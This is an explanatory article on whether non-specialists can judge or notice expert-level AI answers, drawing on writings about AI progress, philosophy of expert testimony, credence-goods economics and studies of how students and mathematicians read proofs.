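# Needing expertise to recognize expert-level AI answers

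## What the claim says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not their answers are right. Most readers can catch a bad mistake on an everyday subject, but not in a research-level derivation or a reaction mechanism in organic chemistry. Some writers on AI conclude from this that users cannot see AI capability above their own competence, so once a model has passed its user in some subject, the user can no longer see it improve. If this invisibility claim is true, public opinion is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, since few voters, journalists or legislators have training in the fields where models have gained most.

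A piece of undergraduate mathematics shows the difficulty on a small scale. Take the functions

fₙ(x) = n x (1 − x²)ⁿ, for x between 0 and 1,

and ask what happens to the area under the curve, the integral of fₙ from 0 to 1, as n grows without limit. One answer goes like this. At x = 0 and x = 1 the function is zero for every n. At any x in between, 1 − x² is less than 1, and its nth power shrinks much faster than the factor n grows, so fₙ(x) tends to 0. Since the function tends to 0 at every point, its integral tends to 0 as well.

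Another answer uses the substitution u = 1 − x², so that x dx = −du/2. The integral becomes n/2 times the integral of uⁿ from 0 to 1, which equals n/(2(n + 1)). This tends to 1/2 as n grows.

The answer 1/2 is right, and the argument for 0 fails only at its last step. The curve has a hump with its top at x = 1/√(2n + 1), and as n grows the hump moves towards zero, getting taller and thinner. At n = 100 it is about 4.3 high and sits near x = 0.07; at n = 10,000 it is about 43 high and sits near x = 0.007. It is then ten times as high and a tenth as wide, so its area is about the same. The hump eventually passes to the left of any given point x > 0, so the value at that point tends to 0, but the area does not. Convergence at each point is not enough to justify moving a limit inside an integral. It would be enough, for instance, to find a single function of finite area that lies above all the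 fₙ. None exists here, because near zero such a function would have to be about as large as 1/(ex), which has infinite area. People who have taken a course in real analysis look for that condition out of habit, while those who haven't see no gap in the argument.

That second person can still check the answers numerically. For n = 100, they can cut the interval into a thousand strips and add up the areas in a spreadsheet. The total is about 0.495, which matches the formula n/(2(n + 1)). One value proves nothing about a limit, but n = 10 gives 0.455 and n = 1,000 gives 0.4995, and together the three values are convincing evidence that the limit isn't zero. The person can then tell which answer to accept without knowing any of the theory, though they won't learn what was wrong with the other one.

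### The claim as writers on AI have made it

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay published by TIME in January 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that AI was still improving but that most people no longer saw it. Several newspapers and magazines had run headlines about a slowdown at the end of 2024, and many news sites did not mention o3, a model with large gains on hard technical tests that OpenAI announced on 20 December. In June 2023 the best model had barely beaten chance on the hardest set of "Google-proof" doctoral-level science questions, which are difficult to answer with a web search. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts in the relevant fields, and o3 then did better still. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and their gains came mostly in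 mathematics, programming and science. After the cool reception of GPT-5 in August 2025, Lovely went further in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, calling much of the progress "effectively invisible to non-experts".

As evidence that AI was already speeding up research, Lovely's TIME essay cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, which reported that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. MIT later reviewed the paper and concluded that it should be withdrawn from public discourse, as Lovely noted in May 2025 on a companion post, Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*. To a reader outside the field, the 44% figure had looked as reliable as any other in the essay.

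Piper (2025), in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, also writes that progress has become less visible to casual observers because improvements now come in specialized domains. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford discusses LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. He argues that the typical voter can no more tell a good model from a great one than a $5 wine from a $500 wine. An article in ACM Queue argues that most people can tell when a first grader's math solution is wrong, but few can tell when a doctoral-level one is.

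### Three claims under one name

Lovely and Wildeford are not making the same argument. Lovely's stated reason why most people will not notice the improvement is that they do not do graduate-level science. That is a matter of exposure. A person who never asks a chemistry question has not failed to judge the answer. Wildeford's voters do have the answers in front of them, and on Wildeford's account they lack the skill to rank them. (Even Wildeford mixes in the other reason, adding that current models are simply too good for what the typical user asks of them.) Three claims need separating:

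1. The judging claim: non-specialists, people without training in the narrow field of a question, cannot tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones.
2. The noticing claim: non-specialists do not notice when models get better at such questions.
3. The underestimation claim: non-specialists believe that AI has progressed less than it has.

The noticing claim does not follow from the judging claim, and underestimation does not follow from the noticing claim, though writers tend to argue as if they did.

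People can miss an improvement for reasons unrelated to their ability to judge it. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, blames a shortage of time, curiosity and affordable access. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had an AI system build a predator-prey simulation in about five minutes, which had taken him several weeks as a beginner a decade earlier. He remarked that people who only ask how to roast a turkey never see such results. They could easily judge them if they did. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gave another reason in an April 2026 post, covered in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Many people, he wrote, formed their opinion on free or outdated models, while those who are most impressed pay for the newest ones and use them for technical work. Simon Willison (2026) gave an example that anyone could test at the time. When asked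 for its knowledge cutoff, ChatGPT's voice mode answered April 2024, because it ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version.

Users may also notice little improvement because models already answer their questions about as well as possible. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that models had "already saturated the chat use case" while still improving fast elsewhere, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* (2025) argues in economic terms that easy questions get near-perfect answers first, which leaves little room for improvement. Progress on hard problems continues, but it takes years to reach daily life, through clinical trials and drug approvals for example. Even a user with perfect judgment would then see little change.

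The step from not noticing progress to underestimating it is weaker still. People who haven't noticed progress themselves may have read about it in the news, and those who accept every fluent answer may well think models are better than they are. People may also underestimate progress for reasons other than poor judgment of answers. Lovely's own explanation for the gloom about GPT-5 was a bad comparison. Reviewers compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. By one measure, GPT-4 could complete half of the programming tasks that take people five minutes, and GPT-5 could complete half of those that take two hours and seventeen minutes.

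There is also a dispute over what people are supposed to be underestimating. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, accepts that models improved after GPT-4 but holds that the improvements were much more focused than before, because companies had turned from building larger models to refining existing ones for particular tasks. On that view, a user who finds the new chatbot much like the old one is not mistaken about the part of AI they use. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to call the gains small, but they are a weaker objection to calling them narrow. And if a specialist is also unimpressed by a new model, a layperson's similar reaction is not evidence that they lack the expertise to see an improvement. Wildeford reports, for example, that Daniel Litt, a professional mathematician who tests models, did not find GPT-5 a noticeable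 improvement for mathematical work.

### From judging to noticing

The judging claim and the noticing claim are still linked, though, and simple arithmetic shows how strongly. A judge's correct acceptance rate, h, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts as correct. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. The difference h − f measures discrimination, which is how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. If all the answers are fluent, a judge who believes every fluent answer has h = 1 and f = 1, so their discrimination is zero. Discrimination is also zero for a judge who believes no answers, because h and f are both 0.

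Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly. The judge will accept a share

ph + (1 − p)f = f + p(h − f)

of its answers. If p rises, the accepted share rises by the same amount multiplied by h − f. Let a model go from 40% correct to 60%. A good judge, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, goes from accepting 42% of its answers to accepting 58%, a difference that will stand out from luck after about eighty answers from each version. A poor judge, with h = 0.6 and f = 0.5, goes from 54% to 56%, and would need around five thousand answers from each version to be equally sure. No single user will keep that tally. Still, the improvement has become faint and has not vanished; it vanishes only when h equals f. So the judging claim comes in degrees, and "cannot tell" usually ought to read "can hardly tell".

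The formula treats h and f as fixed, which is doubtful. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about working with AI, argues in One Useful Thing's *On Working with Wizards* that the better these systems get, the harder it is to know when they are wrong. In the terms above, this means f rises as models improve. The judge will then accept more answers even if the model is no more accurate than before, and will mistake some of its gain in persuasiveness for a gain in accuracy.

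### Use, calculation and understanding

The size of h − f depends as much on the kind of answer as on the judge. People can check some answers by using them. Mollick points out that a driver following wrong GPS directions soon reaches a dead end. Similarly, someone with no knowledge of programming could see that Clark's simulation ran and drew its graphs. But using an answer reveals only the faults that interfere with its use. Clark also thought that some of the code was "pretty ghastly", which a user who could not read code would not have known.

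Other answers can be checked by calculation. The integral is one, and the person checking it needs to know what to compute but not why the theory gives that result. The strictest check of this kind is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, which a small program can verify step by step. For this reason, David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, thinks people will probably know when AI becomes superhuman at mathematics. He worries more about abilities that carry over into fields where checking is hard. As Karpathy points out, developers can improve a model most efficiently where a computer can mark its attempts right or wrong, so the fastest progress tends to come in fields where checking an answer takes little understanding. That counts against the invisibility claim, at least for people who know of the check and can run it.

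A person can check the remaining answers only by understanding them, such as whether a study's methods suit its question or whether a proof in ordinary prose is valid. A single reply from a model can contain answers of different kinds. Mollick gave GPT-5 Pro the first major paper of his career, which reviewers had gone over closely before a journal published it. In under ten minutes the model returned a long critique that identified a small error, previously unnoticed, in linked numbers across two tables. Mollick could confirm the error once he knew of it, but he could not tell whether the model had carried out the other analyses it described. Similarly, the spreadsheet test checks only the value of the integral, so a bungled derivation that happened to end in 1/2 would pass.

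The invisibility claim is most plausible for answers of this last kind, and "specialist" has to be taken narrowly. A physicist is a non-specialist in organic chemistry, and almost everyone is a non-specialist on almost every question. Mollick was an expert in all three of the tasks he set, but still thought he would need expertise in several more fields, including coding, to follow what the systems were doing. *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, from Digressions Impressions, describes models reaching the level of interesting research assistance in its author's own academic field within a single month, but warns that one often cannot spot their errors by eye.

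The difficulty of the question matters too. Specialists can fix the correct answer to a graduate-level exam question in advance, and anyone can then use that answer key to score a model. A research-level question is one that textbooks do not settle. It may take a trained person weeks to answer, or nobody may have answered it yet, so there may be no key. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that he published a four-page brief but withheld the AI's 250,000-page written draft. No number theorist will judge that draft by reading it through. Yet people with no mathematical training heard of the result within days. They relied on indirect evidence, which is evidence outside the content of an answer, such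 as a track record or the agreement of specialists. Direct evidence is what a judge gets by following the content. These people noticed the advance without being able to judge it, so the claim that non-experts cannot judge an answer does not imply that they cannot notice an advance.

Some scholars deny that checking a proof's correctness is enough, even for mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics, and one can accept it and still agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raise a more practical problem in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it, which takes attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in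 one day, and a specialist who could judge any one of them does not have time to judge them all.

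## Philosophical and economic arguments about judging experts

Philosophers have discussed the judging claim, with doctors in place of language models, since the fourth century BC. Plato, in *Charmides*, has Socrates and Critias examine the idea that wisdom is a general ability to tell knowledge from ignorance. Socrates asks how a person with only this ability would test someone who claims to be a doctor. Each science differs from the others in its subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease. Testing a doctor therefore means asking whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatments are right, and only someone who knows medicine can answer that. So the wise man cannot tell a doctor from a pretender. Like any other craftsman, he will recognize only his fellows in the craft. (Critias had himself passed Socrates off as a doctor at the start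 of the dialogue.)

The argument assumes that the only way to test doctors is to assess what they say and prescribe. A patient's family can't do that, but they can see who recovers, find out where the doctor trained and ask what other doctors think. Later philosophers disagree about how well a layperson can judge experts from such evidence.

### Relying on reasons one cannot assess

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that relativity is correct. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that no amount of study would let him follow the case for relativity. A layperson has not done the research behind an expert's claim and may be unable to do it, or to assess or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig holds that the layperson's belief in the claim is still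 rational if the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for instance that the expert has studied the question long and systematically.

Hardwig mainly argues that it is absurd to call a belief rational only if the believer has the evidence for it. Most beliefs in any complex society would then be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. The same would be true of scientists. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they were studying. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one group then spent about 60 analyzing a third of the data. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.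 All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory in light of the result. If it is irrational to rely on reasons one has not assessed, then nobody, including the paper's own authors, believed the result rationally.

Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. Laypeople can raise objections, but only the expert and the expert's colleagues can judge whether an objection is any good, and a layperson may have to accept that it fails even though it still looks convincing. The main exception is when a layperson has reason to doubt the expert's honesty or independence, for example because the expert has a stake in the outcome. Hardwig also grants that fake experts will sometimes deceive careful laypeople, and that when experts disagree, a layperson may have no rational way to choose between them.

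These concessions leave open the hardest part of the problem, which is that B needs good reasons to think A is competent. Hardwig advises checking up on a doctor by asking other doctors, but B can't assess their competence either.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice, while remaining a novice, can be justified in trusting one self-described expert over another when the two contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field worth relying on. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot check it and exoteric if the novice can. Direct justification for an expert's conclusion requires justified belief in the premises and in the step from them to the conclusion. The novice can seldom get this, because most of the premises are esoteric. Goldman thinks indirect justification is sometimes possible. The novice may infer from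 the way an expert argues that this expert knows more than the other and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman lists four other sources of evidence: the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Suppose cracks appear in the walls of a house built on clay. The owner, who knows nothing about soil, asks two structural engineers for an opinion. Reed says the foundation is sinking and needs underpinning, which means putting new concrete beneath it at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. Hall says the cracks open and close as the clay shrinks in summer and swells in winter, and that filling them is enough.

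Both engineers argue from soil tests that the owner can't interpret. She notices that Hall answers each of Reed's points, while Reed never responds to Hall's remark that the cracks look narrower in photographs from last February. Goldman would count this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that Hall knows more. He gives much less weight to quick and smooth answers, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them. The owner can look at the photographs herself, so this part of the argument is exoteric.

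Reed then brings in three colleagues who agree with him. Goldman works out what their agreement is worth with Bayes' rule, on which new evidence should change one's belief in a hypothesis H according to a likelihood ratio: the probability of that evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. Write X(H) for "X believes H". For a single expert X the ratio is

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H).

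If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the ratio for the two together is the one above multiplied by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

This factor measures all the evidence that Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the factor equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. The clearest example is a disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes, but someone who agrees with X in 40% of cases, both when X is right and when X is wrong, also adds no evidence.

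Suppose that Reed diagnoses sinking in 80% of the houses that are sinking (h) and in 20% of those that are not (f). The likelihood ratio, h/f, is 4, so an owner who began with even odds should think it 80% likely that her house is sinking after Reed says it is. If another engineer with the same accuracy inspects the house independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16:1, or about 94%. If three colleagues sign whatever Reed writes, the probability stays at 80%, because they would have signed a wrong diagnosis too. Now suppose that one colleague checks Reed's measurements, and would endorse 90% of his correct diagnoses and 60% of his wrong ones. That colleague's agreement raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, or about 86%, because the colleague might have caught a mistake.

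Goldman accepts that near-unanimity among experts who are at least partly independent is good evidence. When experts are more evenly divided, he doesn't think the novice should simply side with the larger group, since the smaller one may be more reliable or less dependent on a few leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice may presume experts are independent unless there is evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* notes that David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have also challenged Goldman on how much the number of experts on each side should count. The algebra is sound, but how often its condition holds is less clear. Reed's colleagues might have joined his firm because they could tell he was good. Their loyalty would then be some evidence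 about Reed, but it would add no evidence about this particular house beyond his own diagnosis.

Credentials don't help the owner, because both engineers have the same license. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since the certifying body passes people who have mastered what its members regard as the basic methods and facts. Credentials are therefore no more reliable than the certifiers' judgment. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argues that the mental health professions have plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

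A novice can also consider whether an expert has an interest in the answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with funding from drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Still, a novice can often find out who paid for a study without understanding anything else about it. Reed's firm sells underpinning, and Hall works for the insurance company that would have to pay for it, so comparing their interests may not help the owner choose between them.

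Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers without expertise, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time (esoteric) may be one that anyone can judge at another (exoteric). Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outdoors there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Anyone can also see whether a broken air conditioner is running again. When a question has thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among all available medicines, luck is a poor explanation for repeated success.

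The owner can run a test of this kind without knowing any soil mechanics, by fixing a plastic gauge across a crack and reading it every month. If Hall is right, the crack will be narrower by February, and if Reed is right, it will keep widening. Goldman admits that many people can't do anything similar. Jurors, for example, can't investigate an expert witness's past performance. But once some experts have passed tests that laypeople can follow, laypeople have reason to trust those whom these experts train or recommend. This answers the difficulty that Hardwig left, because the chain of experts vouching for other experts can end in something a layperson can see.

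### When the result does not reveal the quality

Now suppose the owner does not wait but pays Reed to underpin the house, and the cracks never come back. This would have happened whether or not the house had been sinking, because a house on deeper foundations no longer moves with the clay near the surface. Reed could therefore have a hundred satisfied customers and have misdiagnosed half of their houses. Hall's record is more informative, because a sinking house that Hall wrongly declares safe will keep cracking.

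Economists call services like Reed's credence goods, a term Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Buyers of a credence good often can't tell even afterwards whether they got what they needed. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast these with ordinary goods such as gasoline, where buyers know in advance what they are getting; search goods such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before they pay; and experience goods such as wine, whose quality buyers discover by drinking it. Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were still fine, and that a patient does as well after an unnecessary appendectomy as after a necessary one. A bad result can also mislead buyers. If a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last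 checkup starts to hurt, the pain does not prove that the dentist was negligent.

The seller of a credence good usually both diagnoses the problem and fixes it, which creates several ways to cheat. A mechanic can recommend more work than the car needs, do less than it needs, or charge for work that nobody did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, survey these kinds of fraud and the conditions under which a market deters them. Profit margins matter a great deal. If Reed makes $500 on filling cracks and $5,000 on underpinning, his customers should discount his advice to underpin, but they have no such reason to doubt his advice to use filler. If he made the same profit on both jobs, he would gain nothing by recommending the wrong one. A customer can also pay for a diagnosis from an engineer who does no building work. In either case, she can judge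 the adviser's incentives even though she can't judge the diagnosis.

Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models a market where buyers can pay to have a recommendation checked, and finds that they gain the most when checking is neither free nor too expensive. If buyers can't afford to check, some of them reject recommendations, including good ones, and the resulting waste cancels what buyers would otherwise have gained. If checking is free, the expert can set prices that take the whole benefit of the recommended treatment. When checking has a moderate cost, the expert can earn credibility more cheaply, and both sides benefit.

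Such models usually assume that the expert knows what the buyer needs and might lie about it. Equal profit margins do not correct an expert who is sincerely mistaken, but records of many cases may expose errors that a single buyer cannot see. An insurer with files on thousands of similar houses can compare how often each engineer recommends underpinning, and can check what happened to the houses whose owners did nothing.

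### Fields where it takes an expert to recognize one

The two engineers work in a field where anyone can see whether a wall has cracked. Nguyen calls a field obvious if it produces results that an average adult can judge. Axe-throwing is obvious, and so is aeronautical engineering, since anyone can see that planes rarely crash. He calls a field subtle if it has no such results, and suggests abstract expressionist painting, number theory and particle physics as examples. A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and no one needs training to see that reactors produce power. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a cognitive island. Plato's conclusion holds there, because only expertise in the field can identify its experts. Nguyen thinks that morality and aesthetics are likely cases, and perhaps philosophy.

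The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whom Nguyen discusses, goes further and argues that every academic discipline is at least subtle. His evidence is that a university dean is helpless to assess a job candidate from another field. The dean has to rely on the department, and even its members often count publications in refereed journals instead of reading them. This shows that the dean can't judge the candidate's work, but not that the department and the journals are bad guides to it.

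Number theory doesn't seem as subtle as Nguyen suggests. He writes that he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage, and few people can. But anyone with a calculator can test many statements of number theory on particular numbers, and the encryption that protects online payments depends on it. Programs can also check formal proofs.

Where a field really is an island, people have only their own judgment to evaluate experts with. Michael Cholbi has argued that moral experts are therefore useless as advisers, because the people who need advice can't recognize a good adviser. Nguyen replies that most people who seek advice already have some competence. For example, if a friend keeps pointing out details in a recording that are obvious once one listens for them, a music lover may reasonably conclude that the friend has the better ear. But people whose judgment is bad enough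 will choose bad advisers by the same method, and the advisers' agreement will make them more confident in their mistakes. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. Diligent, honest people can end up in one, but only if they rely on others to check their beliefs, use those same beliefs to choose whom to rely on, and have no independent check.

A small calculation shows when this method of choosing advisers goes wrong. Suppose that a person is right about a share a of the yes-or-no questions in some field and trusts the advisers who agree with them most often. If an adviser is right about a share q of the questions, and the two make their mistakes independently, they will agree on a share

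aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = (1 − a) + q(2a − 1)

of them. When a is above one half, better advisers agree with the person more often. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time on 66% of questions, and with one who is right 30% of the time on only 42%. For someone who is right 30% of the time, the figures are 34% and 58%, so the worse adviser looks better. At exactly one half, all advisers agree with the person equally often. A novice who merely guesses therefore can't find a good adviser by this method, while a person with systematically wrong views will tend to find a bad one. Nguyen's advice-seekers also learn from explanations, which the calculation leaves out, but an explanation still has to convince the same faulty judgment.

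### Public criteria for trusting scientists

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic, at least about the sciences that bear on public policy. She asks what people with a high-school education and access to the web can find out about those who make scientific claims. They can judge expertise on a scale that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field itself. They can doubt someone's honesty if they find conflicts of interest or misleading quotations. Anderson also has them check whether scientists answer to their colleagues, for example by submitting their work to peer review and responding to criticism. They should then use literature reviews, surveys of specialists and reports by national academies to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. She advises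 them to suspend judgment until there is a consensus.

One of Anderson's tests needs only a written exchange to identify people who ignore their critics. An opponent of evolutionary theory asserts that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist answers with a series of fossil whales in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The opponent repeats the original assertion, and readers who know nothing about fossils can see that this is no answer. But fluent, relevant falsehoods pass the test. Anderson points out that if the opponent had replied, falsely, that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, a layperson could not have faulted the reply for ignoring the evidence.

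Anderson applies her criteria to climate change, starting with a web search and the Wikipedia articles it turns up. They lead to a survey of research papers in which 75% endorsed or took for granted that humans are warming the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In another survey, 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in climate science and found one active researcher. As in Goldman's argument, the large number of signatures meant little without some knowledge of the signers.

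Anderson's own search shows that the information is within a layperson's reach, but not that laypeople would find it or draw the right conclusion. In polls she cites, the share of Americans who believed that most scientists think the world is warming fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010, while the scientists were growing more certain. She blames misleading news coverage, people's tendency to live among others who share their politics, and the way people decide who is an expert. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy expert, against 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%. Many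 of these people were judging the expert by the conclusion, as people on Nguyen's islands have to, although climate science is not an island and they had other evidence in front of them.

Laypeople can therefore fail to use good indirect evidence even when they have it. But outside Nguyen's islands they can have such evidence, contrary to Plato's conclusion. A person may be able to judge how reliable an expert is without being able to judge what the expert says. The owner who reads her gauge every month, for example, still can't follow either engineer's report. She also can't tell from a track record whether an engineer who is right about nine houses in ten is wrong about hers. But she can tell whether an engineer is getting better if she knows how many mistakes there were, even if she doesn't know which houses they were in.

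## Experiments with proofs and explanations written by people

Researchers in mathematics education were testing how well people judge expert writing long before chatbots produced any. They mostly used proofs, because readers are supposed to judge a proof by its content alone. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) notes that a mathematician may believe a theorem because a well-known colleague has announced it, but will still try to read the proof as if the theorem were in question. Experiments with proofs therefore come close to measuring how well people can judge from direct evidence alone.

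### Eight students and four short arguments

Selden and Selden studied eight undergraduates, half of them mathematics majors and half training to teach the subject in secondary schools. All had taken calculus and were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each read four short arguments for the theorem that if the square of a positive integer n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Earlier students had written the arguments for a take-home test.

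Only one of the four is a proof. It starts with an n that is not a multiple of 3, so n equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some integer k. The square of 3k + 1 is 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, and the square of 3k + 2 is 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Both are one more than a multiple of 3, so n² can't be a multiple of 3 unless n is.

Another author supposes that n² is a multiple of 3, writes n = 3m on the next line, and calculates that n² = 9m² = 3(3m²). The algebra is correct, but n = 3m is what the author had to prove. The calculation proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n². In the shortest argument, the author concludes from n × n = 3x that 3 divides n, without giving a reason. The last author splits the problem into odd and even numbers, which has nothing to do with multiples of 3, and makes four mistakes in one line.

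On first reading, the students gave 15 right verdicts out of 32 and 8 wrong ones, and were unsure about the other 9. By the end of a second reading they had 26 right, or 81%. Selden and Selden describe the first result as no better than chance, which is a little harsh, since the students were right in 15 of the 23 cases where they gave a definite verdict. The final result is less impressive than it sounds, because a student who rejected all four arguments would have scored 75%.

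Five of the eight students accepted the real proof at first, and all eight did at the end. Each student also judged three bad arguments, and they accepted these in 8 of 24 judgments at first and 6 at the end. If "unsure" counts as not accepting, the correct acceptance rate h rose from 0.63 to 1 and the false acceptance rate f fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so discrimination, h − f, rose from 0.29 to 0.75. Most of the gain came from students who were unsure about the real proof at first and later accepted it.

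It is unclear how much of this the students would have managed alone, since there was no comparison group and the interviewer was their own instructor. The interviewer never told them which arguments were proofs, but asked questions, explained general conventions, kept them working and, at the end, no longer accepted "unsure" as an answer. One student read the argument for the converse aloud, then said that it looked a lot like the one with the odd and even numbers and that she thought it was a proof. The interviewer, surprised by the comparison, asked her about it and later asked whether she had finished. She began to explain, stopped, sat in silence for half a minute, and then said it wasn't a proof. She started with one of the four verdicts right and ended with all four. But another student spent 15 minutes on the argument with the odd and even numbers and accepted it, after the interviewer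 had suggested that one of its absurd equations might be a slip in notation.

The students caught faulty equations, including some that made no difference to the argument, but mostly missed faults in an argument's overall structure. Only two saw that one argument proved the converse of the theorem, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview. Many relied on a feeling of having understood. One student's final note on the argument for the converse was that it was a proof and the easiest of the four to understand. Yet when the interviewer asked how they read proofs, the students said they carefully checked each step, looked for gaps and tried examples. Selden and Selden remark that students "talk a good line", so people's accounts of how carefully they check proofs are a poor guide to how well they do it.

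### What mathematicians look at

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. The participants read alone and at their own pace while cameras hidden in the screen tracked their eyes. They then marked each argument valid or invalid.

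| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof about multiples of 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Proof of the converse | 0 | 11 |
| Missing step | 5 | 4 |
| Odd and even numbers, many errors | 0 | 9 |
| Integral of 1/x, found by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, with a false step | 0 | 8 |

Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes: the one for the converse, the one with odd and even numbers, and the one about primes. The mathematicians never accepted any of these, while the students accepted them 28 times out of 54 (52%). The students accepted the correct proof 61% of the time, so their discrimination was about 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 18 verdicts on a single correct proof. The mathematicians accepted the correct proof no more often than the students did (58%), so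 their advantage came entirely from rejecting bad arguments.

The argument about primes starts from the assumption that only finitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying them all together and adding 4 gives a number that also leaves remainder 1 but is not divisible by any of them. The next step is the claim that every number with remainder 1 is divisible by some prime with remainder 1, which would give a contradiction. This claim is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. A twelve-year-old could check this counterexample. The students who accepted the argument knew enough to refute it, but they either did not doubt that claim or did not think of trying a number.

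The eye movements point to the same weakness. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulas across the six arguments, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between them, which contain most of the logic. Formulas took up 55% of the students' reading time and 45% of the mathematicians'. The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per argument, against 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines. In the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader went from a line back to the one before and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on steps that needed a justification than on steps that needed none, and for students the difference was 5.0. Inglis and Alcock take this as a sign that the mathematicians were working out why one line should follow from the one before,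 though eye movements can't confirm what readers are thinking.

A reader can also reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which 6 of 13 students rejected a flawed proof in real analysis, but only 2 of the 6 had a valid reason. Some of the students who rejected the argument about primes may merely have disliked it.

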